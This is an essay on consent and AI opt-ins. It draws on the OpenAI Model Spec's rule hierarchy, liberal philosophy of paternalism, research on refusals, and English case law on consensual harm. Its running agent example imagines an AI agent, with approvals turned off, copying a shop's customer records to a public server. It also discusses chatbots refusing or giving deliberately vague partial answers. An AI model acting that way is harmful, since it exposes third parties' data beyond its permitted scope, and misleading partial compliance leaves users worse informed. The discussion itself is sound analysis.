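# Whether a user's opt-in makes otherwise impermissible AI behavior permissible

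## What an opt-in is and what consent can change

In an AI product, an opt-in is a user's deliberate act of switching on a behavior or permission that is off by default. The company that offers the product, its *provider*, decides which protections users may switch off. Some providers let adults ask for sexual content. Some relax a warning or a refusal at a user's request, and makers of coding tools let users allow the software to run commands without stopping for approval. Whether the user's choice makes such conduct permissible when it would otherwise be wrong is a question about consent, which philosophers and lawyers debated long before software existed.

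Three cases will do most of the work in what follows.

A woman uses a companion chatbot, a program that maintains a personal relationship with its user through conversation. The provider has verified that she is an adult. She switches on explicit role-play in the settings.

A man asks a chatbot to help him plan a ten-day water-only fast. Every answer includes a warning and a suggestion that he see a doctor. He replies that he is an adult, has read the warnings and wants the chatbot to leave them out.

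A developer at an online shop uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages on its own. By default, the agent asks for approval before running each command. The developer turns the approvals off and leaves it to work on a machine that also holds the shop's customer records.

Suppose nobody tricked or pressured these users into opting in. Each of them turned the setting on, and the provider can point to that choice if something goes wrong. How far does that choice go toward making the AI's behavior permissible?

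### Consent as the waiver of a claim

Philosophers commonly describe consent as waiving a claim, which is a right that one person holds against another. If Ann has a claim that Ben not cut her skin, he owes it to her not to cut it. If he cuts her anyway, he wrongs *Ann*, who can resent it, demand an apology and perhaps sue. If Ben is a surgeon and Ann agrees to an operation, she waives that claim. The incision is just as deep and hurts as much as it would without her consent, but she no longer has a complaint about it.

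The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, already contains a small, clear example of consent changing what an AI may say. The October 2025 edition sets a default against abusing people (OpenAI, 2025). It also includes an example in which a computer science professor describes himself as short and balding and asks for a roast. OpenAI marks a refusal as a mistake and prefers a reply that jokes about his height and hairline, which would be insulting if he hadn't asked for it.

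In such cases, the claim is against the provider. Whether software can itself owe anyone anything is a separate dispute that matters little here.

Flipping a switch is an event that a server logs, while consent changes what one party owes another. Flipping the switch counts as valid consent if and only if three conditions hold. The person must be *competent*, meaning old enough and clear-headed enough to understand the choice and weigh it. They must have adequate *information* about what will happen and what could go wrong, in enough detail to make the decision, though they don't need expert knowledge. And they must act *voluntarily*, free of force, threats and manipulation that leaves them a choice in name only. A nine-year-old who turns on explicit role-play on a parent's tablet produces the same log entry as the woman does, but is too young to consent.

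### Four things an opt-in might do

People who say "but the user agreed to it" can mean any of four things:

1. The user can no longer complain of being wronged.
2. The provider's act was permissible, all things considered.
3. The provider had to do what the user asked.
4. The user, and not the provider, bears the loss if harm follows.

A waiver delivers the first. The other three need further argument, and each of the running cases shows a different gap.

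By turning the approvals off, the developer gives up any complaint that the agent ran a command without asking. If the agent then copies the customer table to a public server while hunting for a bug, the developer is in a poor position to protest. But the customers never touched the setting, and their complaints are enough to make the act wrong. Even when no outsider is involved, whether the user has a complaint and whether the act is permissible can be separate questions. Some people think a chatbot should not coach a willing man through day thirty of a fast because the damage is too grave, while others think that is his own business. They can agree that he would have no grievance and still disagree about whether the coaching was permissible, which would make no sense if his having no grievance entailed that it was.

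Consent can help make an act permissible, but it doesn't create a duty to perform it. A boxer who is willing to take a punch has no right to an opponent. Likewise, the companion user's willingness removes one objection to the provider's writing explicit scenes for her, but the provider may still decline because of cost, reputation or distaste. If she bought a subscription that advertised the feature, the provider owes her the feature or her money back. That duty comes from the provider's promise, not from her consent to the content.

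Suppose the man who is fasting faints on day eight, hits his head and gets a hospital bill. He can hardly complain that the chatbot didn't warn him about fainting, because he told it not to. Who pays is a separate question. If the chatbot also got his salt intake wrong by a factor of ten, his opt-in doesn't cover that error, because he waived only the warnings. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an incision has no complaint about the incision but can still recover damages for a sponge the surgeon left inside. Who pays can also depend on things unrelated to consent, such as whether a public health service covers the bill, and courts require more than general willingness before they leave a loss with the person who suffered it.

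### Ulpian's maxim, and harm versus risk

Lawyers express the first of the four effects with the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a willing person suffers no wrong. *Consensual harm*, Bestgen's column on English and Scots law, traces it to the Roman jurist Ulpian, who wrote *nulla iniuria est, quae in volentem fiat* in the early third century. The line survives in the emperor Justinian's Digest, a collection of legal writings compiled about three hundred years later.

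The maxim comes from Ulpian's discussion of *iniuria*, which in this part of Roman law meant something like an affront to a person's standing. He imagined someone selling another man's son with the son's agreement. The son cannot sue in his own name, because he was willing, but the father can still sue in his, because the sale also affected his honor. The shop's customers are in more or less the father's position, since someone else's consent does not remove their complaint.

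In the modern version, as Bestgen puts it, Jack cannot sue Jill for an injury if he knew the risks fully and accepted them freely. Rugby and boxing are the standard examples, but they differ in a way that matters a good deal for software. A boxer agrees to be punched, so he consents to a harm, at least as far as the bruises go. A rugby winger who breaks a collarbone consented only to the risk of that harm when he agreed to play.

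The information condition is harder to meet when someone consents to a risk. Someone who agrees to a tattoo needs to know roughly what a tattoo is and that the needle hurts, but someone who accepts a risk also needs some idea of the odds and of how bad the bad outcomes are. The waiver covers only the risk that the person accepted, so it is narrower than it may look after the event. The winger consents to a hard tackle, but not to a kick in the head from a player who has lost his temper.

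Nearly every AI opt-in is consent to a risk. The woman wants the role-play and does not think of it as a harm, but if she has considered the risk, she accepts some chance of relying on the chatbot more than she would like. The man accepts a greater chance of missing a danger sign, and the developer accepts some chance of a wrecked database.

A setting also differs from a tackle in that it stays on. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent without approvals does serious damage in one task out of a thousand. A developer in a hurry might reasonably accept that risk for a single task. Over 500 independent tasks, however, the chance of serious damage at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If approvals cut the rate to one in a hundred thousand, the chance over the same 500 tasks would be about half a percent. The developer turns the setting on once, probably thinking of one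 afternoon's work, and takes on the 39 percent risk. Real rates are much less tidy and shift with every new model, so even a conscientious provider may struggle to tell its users what they are accepting.

### How a provider makes a rule waivable

A provider can decide which of its rules can be set aside on request, though it cannot decide what consent changes morally. OpenAI makes these decisions more openly than most. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. Instructions from a higher level override those from a lower level, so a rule's level determines who can set it aside.

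| Level | Who can set the rule aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody: not users, not developers, not OpenAI's own system messages | No sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message (text that it adds to the model's input) | No erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |
| Developer | Developers who build products on the model | A short disclaimer with medical, legal or financial information |
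| User | Users and developers, if they say so explicitly | No gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication | No swearing |

In the last row's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing without mentioning it. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as it can on that bottom level, and it reserves the root level for rules it thinks everyone needs. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a later commentary by OpenAI, describes root and system rules together as hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. Defaults are the model's best guess at what people want until they state a preference.

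Run the three cases through the table and each turns out to involve several rules at once.

Under the 2025 text, the rule against erotica sits at system level, so the woman's request alone doesn't lift it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train and gets one with the explicit parts left out. But the company can lift the rule for her through a system message, and it wrote at the time that it was exploring a "grown-up mode" of that kind. No setting can lift the root-level rule against drawing a user into a relationship that undermines her capacity or desire for human ones. OpenAI could therefore turn on explicit scenes for her, but turning on a companion that tells her she needs nobody else would violate its own text.

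The man wants the nagging to stop, but how much of it he can remove depends on which rule produced it, and he can't see that from the chat window. The medical disclaimer is a developer-level rule, so a company that runs a fasting app could drop it, but on a literal reading of the text he could not. Guidance on mental health conversations sits lower, at user level. In one of its examples, a user who hates her body asks how to starve herself without others noticing, and the model should kindly decline and offer to look for alternatives. Above both are root rules against enabling self-harm and against advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong.

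For agents, OpenAI's root-level rules require the model and the user to share a clear *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The user can set a wide scope, for instance through an "auto-apply code" setting, but the agent must stay within it even when going outside it would help the user. Rules on other people's privacy are also at root level, so the developer in the example can decide how often the agent asks but not what it may do with the customers' addresses.

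Age explains why there is a system level. Root rules are the same for every user, so they cannot include a rule that should bind a fifteen-year-old but not a forty-year-old. If the rule were at user level, the fifteen-year-old could lift it by typing a sentence. The rule needs a level where it can vary between users but users cannot change it, and OpenAI names age as a reason for having one. This fits the competence condition rather well, because a child's assurance that he is old enough to choose is not much evidence that he is. OpenAI has since extended this idea. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles, which cover users from 13 to 17. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves people into a teen version if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they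 are under 18.

The levels in the table record who has *authority* over a rule, and OpenAI accordingly calls the whole arrangement a "chain of command". The person with authority is often not the person the rule protects, so the table is not a theory of consent. A developer can remove the medical disclaimer for thousands of users who never asked to lose it. The professor who wants a roast can set aside the rule against abuse, but nothing in that rule stops a user from setting it aside to get cruel lines about a coworker. Of the three, only the professor has waived a claim of his own.

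OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, and regrouped the rules under five values. The foundation is fidelity to what people intend, and the other four are keeping harm low, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The rules for opting in changed little. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two texts and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of root rules, users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and hints are still enough to override guidelines. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports that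 most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

OpenAI shifted the emphasis of the root level from physical harm toward exposing private information and breaking the law, which Mowshowitz thinks is a change for the worse. It also demoted the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, and distinguished more firmly between what a user has asked for and what the model guesses the user would like. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user may explicitly ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from a guess about what the user wants to hear.

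A passage that Mowshowitz quotes applies similar thinking to regret. The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. This fits the view of consent as an *act*, since a prediction that someone would agree waives nothing. Similarly, a chatbot that expects the man to regret his fast may say so and ask him to think again, but its prediction does not mean that he refuses.

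Neither OpenAI nor anyone else can tell from this which level a rule *ought* to sit at. Four views bear on that, and they answer different questions. Some philosophers hold that informed adults may accept any risk to themselves, so nothing remains to object to once consent is valid and the harm falls on the person who gave it. Others ask whether consent has limits, and hold that some injuries are so serious that nobody's agreement makes it permissible to inflict them. A more skeptical group looks at how people actually use settings pages and argues that the user often hasn't consented in the first place. Those who stress that consent covers only the person who gives it ask who else can still complain once the user has waived their own complaints. In the developer's case, that is everyone who ever ordered from the shop.

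## The view that informed adults may accept any risk to themselves

Leaving aside the shop and its customers, this section considers cases where only the person who turned the setting on can get hurt. The man planning his fast comes closest to that. Many people think this alone decides his case, because it's his body, he has read the warnings, and nobody else should overrule him for his own good.

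The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave this view its classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his *harm principle*, society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people, never just for the adult's own good. Mill applied the principle to public opinion as well as criminal law, since he thought both could coerce people. He excluded children, and he acknowledged that hardly anything a person does affects only himself. For example, a man's drinking may leave his family hungry. Mill argued that society may hold the man to his duty to feed his children, whatever made him neglect it, but may not punish him for the drinking itself.

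### Mill's reasons

Mill appealed to utility rather than abstract rights, so he had to explain why leaving people alone works out better. Part of his answer is that a person usually cares more about his own life than anyone else does, and he knows far more about it. Society can rely only on general presumptions, which may be false and which outsiders will often misapply even when they are true.

A chatbot's warning about fasting is a general presumption of this kind. The man may have done this six times before, or he may have a heart condition, and the chatbot can't tell which. But Mill's point covers only part of what the man needs to know. The man is the authority on why he wants to fast and how much discomfort he can stand, but having a right over his own body doesn't make him an authority on what happens to the potassium in his blood on day eight.

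Mill's other reason would hold even if the outsiders were always right. He thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows only with use, and that a way of living is worth more to a person because it is his own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes how people might lose that judgment. In one pattern, an assistant told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating, substance use and careers, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. The users kept asking whether things were okay, and they frequently adopted the assistant's rules as their own without thinking them through. Mill would have minded this even though nobody forced them, but his principle gives no one the right to stop them.

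Mill rules out compulsion and penalties, but he wants people to reason with a reckless man, plead with him, and even press unrequested advice on him. He also approves of making sellers label poisons, because no buyer can wish not to know that what he is buying is poisonous. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer, which would sometimes make the poison impossible to get and always make it expensive. So the man can't quote Mill against the warnings, though he could quote him against a law that required a doctor's note before anyone could ask a chatbot about fasting.

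### From a free citizen to a willing provider

Utility is a weak basis for a principle that is supposed to hold without exceptions, because if people chose badly in some area of life, interfering there could do more good than harm. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, avoided this problem in *Harm to Self* (1986) by comparing a person to a sovereign state. If a country governs itself badly, a neighbor that could do better still may not send in troops, or even a few helpful officials, without permission, however much good they would do. Feinberg thought an adult has the same sort of authority over his body, his privacy and the big decisions about how to live, because the life is his, whether or not he decides well.

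Feinberg did accept *soft paternalism*, which means stepping in when a choice isn't informed or voluntary enough to be the person's own, and he set demanding standards for voluntariness. He rejected *hard paternalism*, which overrides an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. For an AI product, the argument runs like this:

1. A competent adult is sovereign over matters that mainly concern himself.
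2. His own good does not outweigh that sovereignty, however large the benefit or small the intrusion.
3. Knowingly and voluntarily risking his own health is one of those matters.
4. So the state may not forbid him to take the risk for his own sake.
5. If a person may take a risk, others may help him take it.
6. So a provider may supply the help he asks for.

Feinberg's argument stops at step 4 because his book is about what the criminal law may prohibit. A company that writes fasting plans also needs step 5, which the earlier steps don't imply. A bank may be wrong to lend a country enough money to ruin it, even though the country's neighbor has no right to invade to stop the borrowing.

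Mill offers something like step 5. He argues that if people may act at their own peril, they must be free to discuss what to do, so others may advise a person to do anything that person may do. He hesitates only when the adviser makes a living from it. Mill would let people gamble, and he finds considerable force in the case against public gambling houses, but he declines to say whether it justifies punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee gains almost nothing from one customer's fast, but a companion app that earned more the longer its users stayed would be much closer to the gambling house.

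Many people who complain about refusals think the provider *wrongs* the user by turning him down, which is a stronger conclusion than step 6. But sovereignty protects against interference, and a private refusal isn't coercion. After a chatbot declines to plan his fast, the man can still do everything he could do before. Mill himself says we may avoid a person whose conduct we dislike and withhold favors from him, and the philosopher Seana Shiffrin defends a similar freedom to refuse to take part. Getting from "the state may not forbid it" to "the provider may not refuse it" requires a further premise showing that the refusal works like a prohibition.

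Market power might supply that premise. A traveler who reaches the only inn for thirty miles at midnight has nowhere else to go, and English common law required innkeepers to accept travelers unless they had a good reason to refuse. If one company, or three companies with identical rules, controlled nearly all access to usable medical information, the fasting man would be in the same position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) can be cited on both sides. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology, comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to impose few rules that nobody can lift. It also trusts that developers who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market, and any single refusal matters less when the market is more open.

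The inn analogy fits the fasting man poorly, because he can try another chatbot, a library or a doctor. It better fits someone whose insurer answers every medical question through one assistant. But innkeepers could always turn away a drunk with a knife, and even this person would be entitled only to a fair reason for any refusal, not to whatever he asked for.

### Paternalism in OpenAI's rulebook

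OpenAI prefers defaults that users can lift, which is close to Mill in spirit, but its rules don't follow his principle. The 2025 text lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's goals. Mill would not have let a legislature protect competent users from themselves, but he would have objected less to a company restraining its own product, because that doesn't compel anyone. Constantin reports that the 2026 edition keeps firm limits only where people need protection, which could still include protecting a user from his own request.

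The newer edition also says more about what respecting a choice involves. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes describes two ways a model can fail. It can follow instructions literally or seek immediate approval, which makes it least useful in cases the user didn't foresee, or it can privately decide what someone "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more slowly. The model may raise these things with the user, but the user still decides, as with the angry email. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. Mowshowitz discusses all this under the heading "Your Funeral" and interprets the position as saying that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

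In the case of the fast, this leads to roughly the same answer Mill would give. The chatbot asks the man whether he has thought about how he will start eating again, then accepts his answer. The passage does not specify how often the chatbot may ask, but its wording suggests a limit, since by the fifth reminder the man is no longer overlooking anything.

### What a refusal costs

Critics of cautious chatbots say that refusals have drawbacks, and researchers have begun to measure them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people in the United States eight chatbot exchanges each. Every exchange started from an innocent-looking question and a motive for asking it. For example, the motive for requesting classic jokes was either to collect them for a coffee-table book or to rework them to offend particular groups.

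The chatbot answered in full, refused flatly, refused with reasons, offered a safer topic, or gave what Zheng and colleagues call *partial compliance*, a deliberately vague answer that sounds cooperative but leaves out anything a person could act on. Participants rated the reply on seven-point scales, including helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. All four alternatives scored worse than a full answer. Flat refusal scored worst, and partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusal did. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall, and people preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions.

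If people rate full answers that highly even when playing the villain, their ratings can't show that they were entitled to the answers. The ratings also come from role-play with ready-made replies, so the participants had no personal stake in the answers. An anti-paternalist should dislike partial compliance more than the participants did, because a man who gets a vague fasting plan may think it is adequate and not realize that he needs to look elsewhere, as he would after a flat refusal.

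Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations instead. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case, using only requests with some sign of risk, across 15 mostly older models. The data allowed 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model and one pool of users. In seven, a refusal cut the share of users who wrote again by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, about 17 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it fell to 13 points and then 10 in two later versions.

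People with risky requests tend to leave early whatever the answer, so a naive comparison would have made refusals look far worse. For Koala-13b, an early open model, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after. Staying can also be hard to interpret. In one pool of GPT-3.5 users, refusals may have increased the number who wrote again, but 78 percent of the non-empty follow-ups retried or escalated the refused request. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products, because the logs come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers.

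Neither study followed anyone after the chat. A user who leaves may have found a better source, or he may be on day four of a fast with no plan. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes a dilemma between restriction that drives people to disengage or look for workarounds and uncritical compliance that gives up a duty of care. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about refusals in mental health support, and found that the experience includes what users expected beforehand, the wording, any referral to other help, and what happened afterward. Counting who sends the next message misses most of that. Refusals do have drawbacks for users, and blunt ones have greater drawbacks, but nobody has yet measured whether they make people worse at running their own lives, which was Mill's concern.

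### Slavery, insurance and cigarettes

Mill made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. He thought the contract should be void even if the seller knows exactly what he is doing and harms nobody else. Mill argued that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and that a man who sells himself uses one choice to give up all the later ones. He concluded that nobody can claim a freedom "not to be free". But if society may protect a man's future liberty against his present choice, it's hard to see why it should do so only for slavery, since a ten-day fast that ends in brain damage also removes many later choices.

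Feinberg rejected Mill's reason but kept most of his conclusion. A sovereign state can dissolve itself into another, so a sovereign person could in principle sign himself away. But no court could reliably tell whether he had done so fully voluntarily, and a mistake would be catastrophic, so the law does better to presume that such a signature is never fully voluntary. A simpler reply is that voiding the contract still lets the man serve his master for as long as he likes, and only means that nobody may force him to return when he leaves. On that reading, Mill's exception concerns revocability rather than risk-taking, which fits his remark that almost all engagements, apart from those about money, should allow some freedom to back out. A user may therefore turn warnings off, but a setting that he could never turn back on would be objectionable for the same reason as the slavery contract, though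 on a smaller scale.

Gerald Dworkin's "Paternalism" (1972) started from the slavery exception. He argued that if society may void a slavery contract to preserve a wider range of freedom, it may sometimes limit other choices for the same reason. He thought rational people would agree to certain limits in advance, much as they buy insurance, because they know they can be ignorant, weak-willed or under pressure. Odysseus did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said while the Sirens sang. Dworkin had in mind choices that are dangerous and irreversible, choices made under extreme pressure, and dangers that people know about but don't take to heart. He put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and required them to use the least restrictive method even if it costs more.

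But Odysseus actually gave the order. The claim that a rational person *would* agree to a limit is only a prediction, which can't bind the man any more than it could waive his claims. People would also choose different limits. A monk who fasts every Lent might want none, while someone who has talked himself into foolish diets before might want a strict one. Software can let them make that choice themselves. The day before he starts, the man could tell the chatbot to bring back the warnings on day five and to refuse any request to go past day ten. Dworkin's argument would then apply only to people who would benefit from such an arrangement but never get around to making one, and there are probably many of them. For them, his own demand for the least restrictive method favors a well-timed question over a refusal.

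Sarah Conly disputes Mill's claim about knowledge. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she draws on psychological research to argue that people regularly choose means that defeat their own ends. They are too optimistic about their own chances, and they discount the future too heavily. Conly supports banning cigarettes because most smokers want to be alive and well at seventy, and a ban would help them achieve that. She doesn't think this insults anyone, since everyone has the same failings, including legislators. She holds that such a measure must serve people's own long-term ends, it must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure may be available.

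Feinberg could answer that a badly governed country is still sovereign. Conly would reply that this only repeats what she is questioning, which is why authority over one's own life should matter so much when one uses it to wreck one's own plans. Neither is likely to persuade the other. A better reply to Conly, on her own terms, is that people's goals in fasting vary. A cigarette ban can rely on a nearly universal wish to avoid lung cancer, but people fast for religion, for weight, in protest, or to find out whether they can. A provider that overrules someone who is fasting has to guess his goal while also considering its own legal exposure. Conly's conditions also count against repeated disclaimers. She requires that a measure work, and printing the same sentence again fails that test if a man has already scrolled past it twenty times. She does have a strong point about day six of a fast,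 when the person fasting may feel wonderful and think that the risks apply to other people.

### The ten-day fast

The man said he had read the warnings. If they contained only the advice that fasting can be dangerous and that he should see a doctor, they gave him nothing he could weigh. So the chatbot should give him one paragraph explaining the specific risks before it drops the other warnings. He may faint, most likely when he stands up quickly. His sodium and potassium can shift far enough to disturb his heartbeat. Ordinary doses of some diabetes and blood pressure drugs can become dangerous when he isn't eating. When he starts to eat again, he risks *refeeding syndrome*, a sharp and potentially fatal fall in phosphate and other minerals in the blood. If he reads this and still wants to go ahead, he is about as well informed as most adults are about most of the risks they take.

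The provider may then drop the standing disclaimer, the suggestion to see a doctor, the list of general risks and the expressions of concern without wronging the user.

Some sentences that look like warnings are part of the answer. When he asks what to eat on day eleven, the correct reply is "very little, and slowly, because of refeeding", and a menu alone would be bad advice. If he asks whether a fluttering heartbeat is normal, he should get the truth even if it is alarming, because he waived only the repetition of warnings. Mill's poison label is another example of a warning that should stay.

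*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for chatbots that act as fiduciaries, meaning advisers who must put the user's interests first. For a user who wants tips on the best vape, it suggests weighing whether the harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it falls on anyone else. A vaper has years to change his mind, while the worst outcomes of a fast can arrive within hours. That is a reason for the AI to react quickly to anything new the man reveals, but not to keep repeating what he already knows.

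Suppose he mentions on day three that he takes insulin. He accepted the risks of fasting as he understood them, and fasting on insulin carries a different and much larger one. The chatbot should say so plainly and tell him to speak to a doctor before his next dose, and it may well decline to plan any further. If he wants to extend the fast from ten days to thirty, he needs a new warning, because he accepted only the risk of ten. If he plans to drive his daughter's swim team home on day nine, he puts the children at risk too. If he has had an eating disorder or turns out to be seventeen, his choice may never have been competent and voluntary. If he says he hopes not to survive, he is talking about suicide, and many people deny that consent settles whether the chatbot may help with that.

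Mill argues that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a danger and not a certainty, the bystander should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think. Suppose that on day eight the fasting man's messages become muddled and he mentions that his heart is racing. The chatbot can't grab him, but it can stop planning the fast and tell him to call an ambulance, whatever he switched off at the start. While clear-headed, he accepted the risk that this might happen, but he hasn't decided to carry on now that it has, and he can't make that decision in his present state.

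## The view that some serious harms cannot be consented to

Suppose the fasting man is thinking clearly and asks for something certain to injure him. Mill and Feinberg would let an informed adult go ahead. Criminal courts often won't, at least when another person inflicts the injury. English judges have debated the reasons at length.

### R v Brown

In 1987, British police found a collection of home videos during an unrelated investigation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Laskey, Jaggard and Brown v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the videos showed sadomasochistic sex among several dozen men over about ten years. The men beat, branded and cut one another by agreement and in private, and they had a code word for stopping. Some of the wounds left scars, but nobody caught an infection or needed a doctor.

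Prosecutors used the Offences against the Person Act 1861. English law ranks assaults by the injury they cause. *Common assault* is the least serious and requires no injury, and everyone agrees that consent is a defense to it. *Actual bodily harm* is next, and means any hurt that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is more than "transient and trifling", so the marks of a caning can be enough. *Wounding* means breaking through the full thickness of the skin, and *grievous bodily harm* means really serious injury.

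The men faced charges of actual bodily harm and wounding. When the trial judge ruled that consent was no defense, they pleaded guilty. One of them, Anthony Brown, got two years and nine months in prison. An appeal court upheld the convictions but cut his sentence to three months because the men hadn't realized they were committing crimes.

Five of the men appealed to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, and lost by three votes to two in *R v Brown* (1993). Lord Templeman reasoned that earlier judges had accepted consent as a defense to injury only during lawful activities, such as surgery or boxing. Whether to add sadomasochism was therefore a question of policy, and he opposed it. The men's lawyers had argued that people may do what they like with their own bodies. Templeman called this a slogan and added that the men had injured each other's bodies, not their own. He also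 doubted some of the consent because there was evidence of drink, drugs and very young participants. But his main objection, that "pleasure derived from the infliction of pain is an evil thing," would have applied equally to sober adults.

Lord Jauncey put more weight on danger. He thought luck had spared the men serious injury, since wounds can turn septic and someone drunk or excited can easily go further than his partner agreed to. Unlike boxers, the men had no referee. He also thought the court had to consider everyone who might do the same things, including people who would take less care. Lord Lowry agreed with both of them and added the practical argument that it is much easier to tell a significant injury from a trivial one than to sort significant injuries into grades. He therefore drew the line just above common assault.

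Lord Mustill, dissenting, thought the prosecutors had used a statute about brutality because they could find no other that covered private sex. He considered ten situations in which people get hurt with some sort of consent, from dueling to playground horseplay, and found no theory that fitted them all. Professional boxers try to knock each other unconscious for money, and as far as he could see this was legal only because society chooses to tolerate it. He noted that if a sadomasochistic encounter went badly wrong, the ordinary law could punish whoever caused the serious injury. Lord Slynn, also dissenting, would have let adults consent in private to anything short of serious harm and left any stricter rule to Parliament.

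Much of the judges' disagreement came from their starting assumptions. Jauncey treated causing an injury as a crime unless there was a reason to allow it. Mustill looked for a reason to forbid it, but said he would have reached much the same conclusion as Jauncey if he had started from Jauncey's assumption.

### What counts as a good reason

In a 1981 case about two youths who settled an argument with their fists, the court held that people should not cause each other actual bodily harm "for no good reason", even if they have agreed to it. Since *Brown*, consent has been no defense in England to actual bodily harm or worse unless the courts recognize a good reason for the activity. The recognized activities include surgery, boxing, contact sports, tattooing, ear-piercing, the ritual circumcision of boys and "dangerous exhibitions". The list also included a parent's physical punishment of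 a child, which is an odd fit because the child doesn't consent.

Brown and two of the others complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the prosecution had violated their right to a private life. The Independent's *Prosecution of sado-masochists necessary in a democracy* reported that the judges unanimously disagreed because they considered the interference necessary to protect health. The ruling allows European states to punish such conduct but doesn't require them to.

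English judges spent the next three decades deciding which other activities belonged on the list. In *Wilson* (1996), a husband had branded his initials on his wife's buttocks with a hot knife because she wanted a tattoo and he didn't know how to do one. The appeal judges quashed his conviction because they saw no logical difference between the brand and a tattoo, and because they thought consensual activity between spouses in private should not be prosecuted. In *BM* (2018), a registered tattooist had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple, and had split a third customer's tongue. All three had asked for the procedures and were pleased with the results, but he lost his appeal. The judges noted that most of the accepted activities either bring some social benefit or would seem unreasonable to punish, but they refused to add new ones case by case unless they were closely analogous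 to an existing one.

Parliament then wrote part of the rule into statute. Under section 71 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, consent is no defense to actual bodily harm or worse inflicted for anyone's sexual gratification. The one exception is that someone who has sex with a partner they know has a sexually transmitted infection can consent to the risk of catching it.

*Martin Hobday v R* (2025), a Court of Appeal case, also concerned initials. A girl of 17 who was looking for drugs met Hobday outside a bar in Coventry and went home with him. After sex, she began carving his initial into her buttock with a craft knife and asked him to finish it. He did, but refused when she asked him to make it bleed more. A few days later she sent him a photograph and commented that it looked better. The prosecution accepted that her consent was legally valid, but Hobday was still guilty. The court doubted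 that *Wilson* was right and rejected the idea that marriage could make a criminal injury lawful. It pointed out that cutting is a common form of self-harm among vulnerable young people, and saw no good reason to let others do it to them. It also said that consent can be a reason not to prosecute and matters a great deal in sentencing.

Mrs. Wilson and the girl in Coventry asked for much the same thing, a man's initial on the buttock, and nobody disputed that either of them meant it. One case ended in an acquittal and the other in 20 months in prison. If the consent was valid in both cases, it can't explain the difference. The judges were evaluating the activity: what the injury was for, who did it and in what conditions. Mustill had already recognized this about surgery. A patient's consent alone could not make it lawful for a stranger to open his chest, so consent must be only one of several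 things that make the operation lawful.

The limits of consent are hard to derive from the idea of consent itself, because the list depends on what judges have valued at various times. The judges in *BM* admitted that its categories were "at best ad hoc". In 1993, it covered a punch meant to cause a brain injury but not a caning that two adults enjoyed.

Consent can fail as a defense even when the activity is on the list of exceptions. In *Mohammad Alazawi v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man with no medical training who circumcised Muslim boys in their homes and told many of the parents that he was a doctor. Religious circumcision is lawful, and the parents had agreed to it. But the judges held that the exception does not protect someone whose methods fall so far below those of a competent and careful non-medical circumciser that the child runs a significant and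 unnecessary extra risk. Alazawi had injected babies with an anesthetic that he had no right to use, and the court upheld his convictions.

### Lines drawn elsewhere

The Model Penal Code (1962), from which many American states took parts of their criminal law, places the limit higher. Under section 2.11, consent is a defense to bodily injury unless the injury is serious, meaning that it involves a substantial risk of death, serious and permanent disfigurement, or a long loss of the use of some part of the body. Consent to serious injury is a defense only when the injury is a foreseeable hazard of sport or another lawful joint activity, or when there is a separate justification, as with medical treatment. Consent fails if the person was plainly too young, ill or drunk to judge reasonably, or if someone obtained it by force or deception. Under this rule, the man who cut off the ear would have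 had no defense. Most of the men in *Brown* probably would have had one, although a prosecutor could have argued about the branding.
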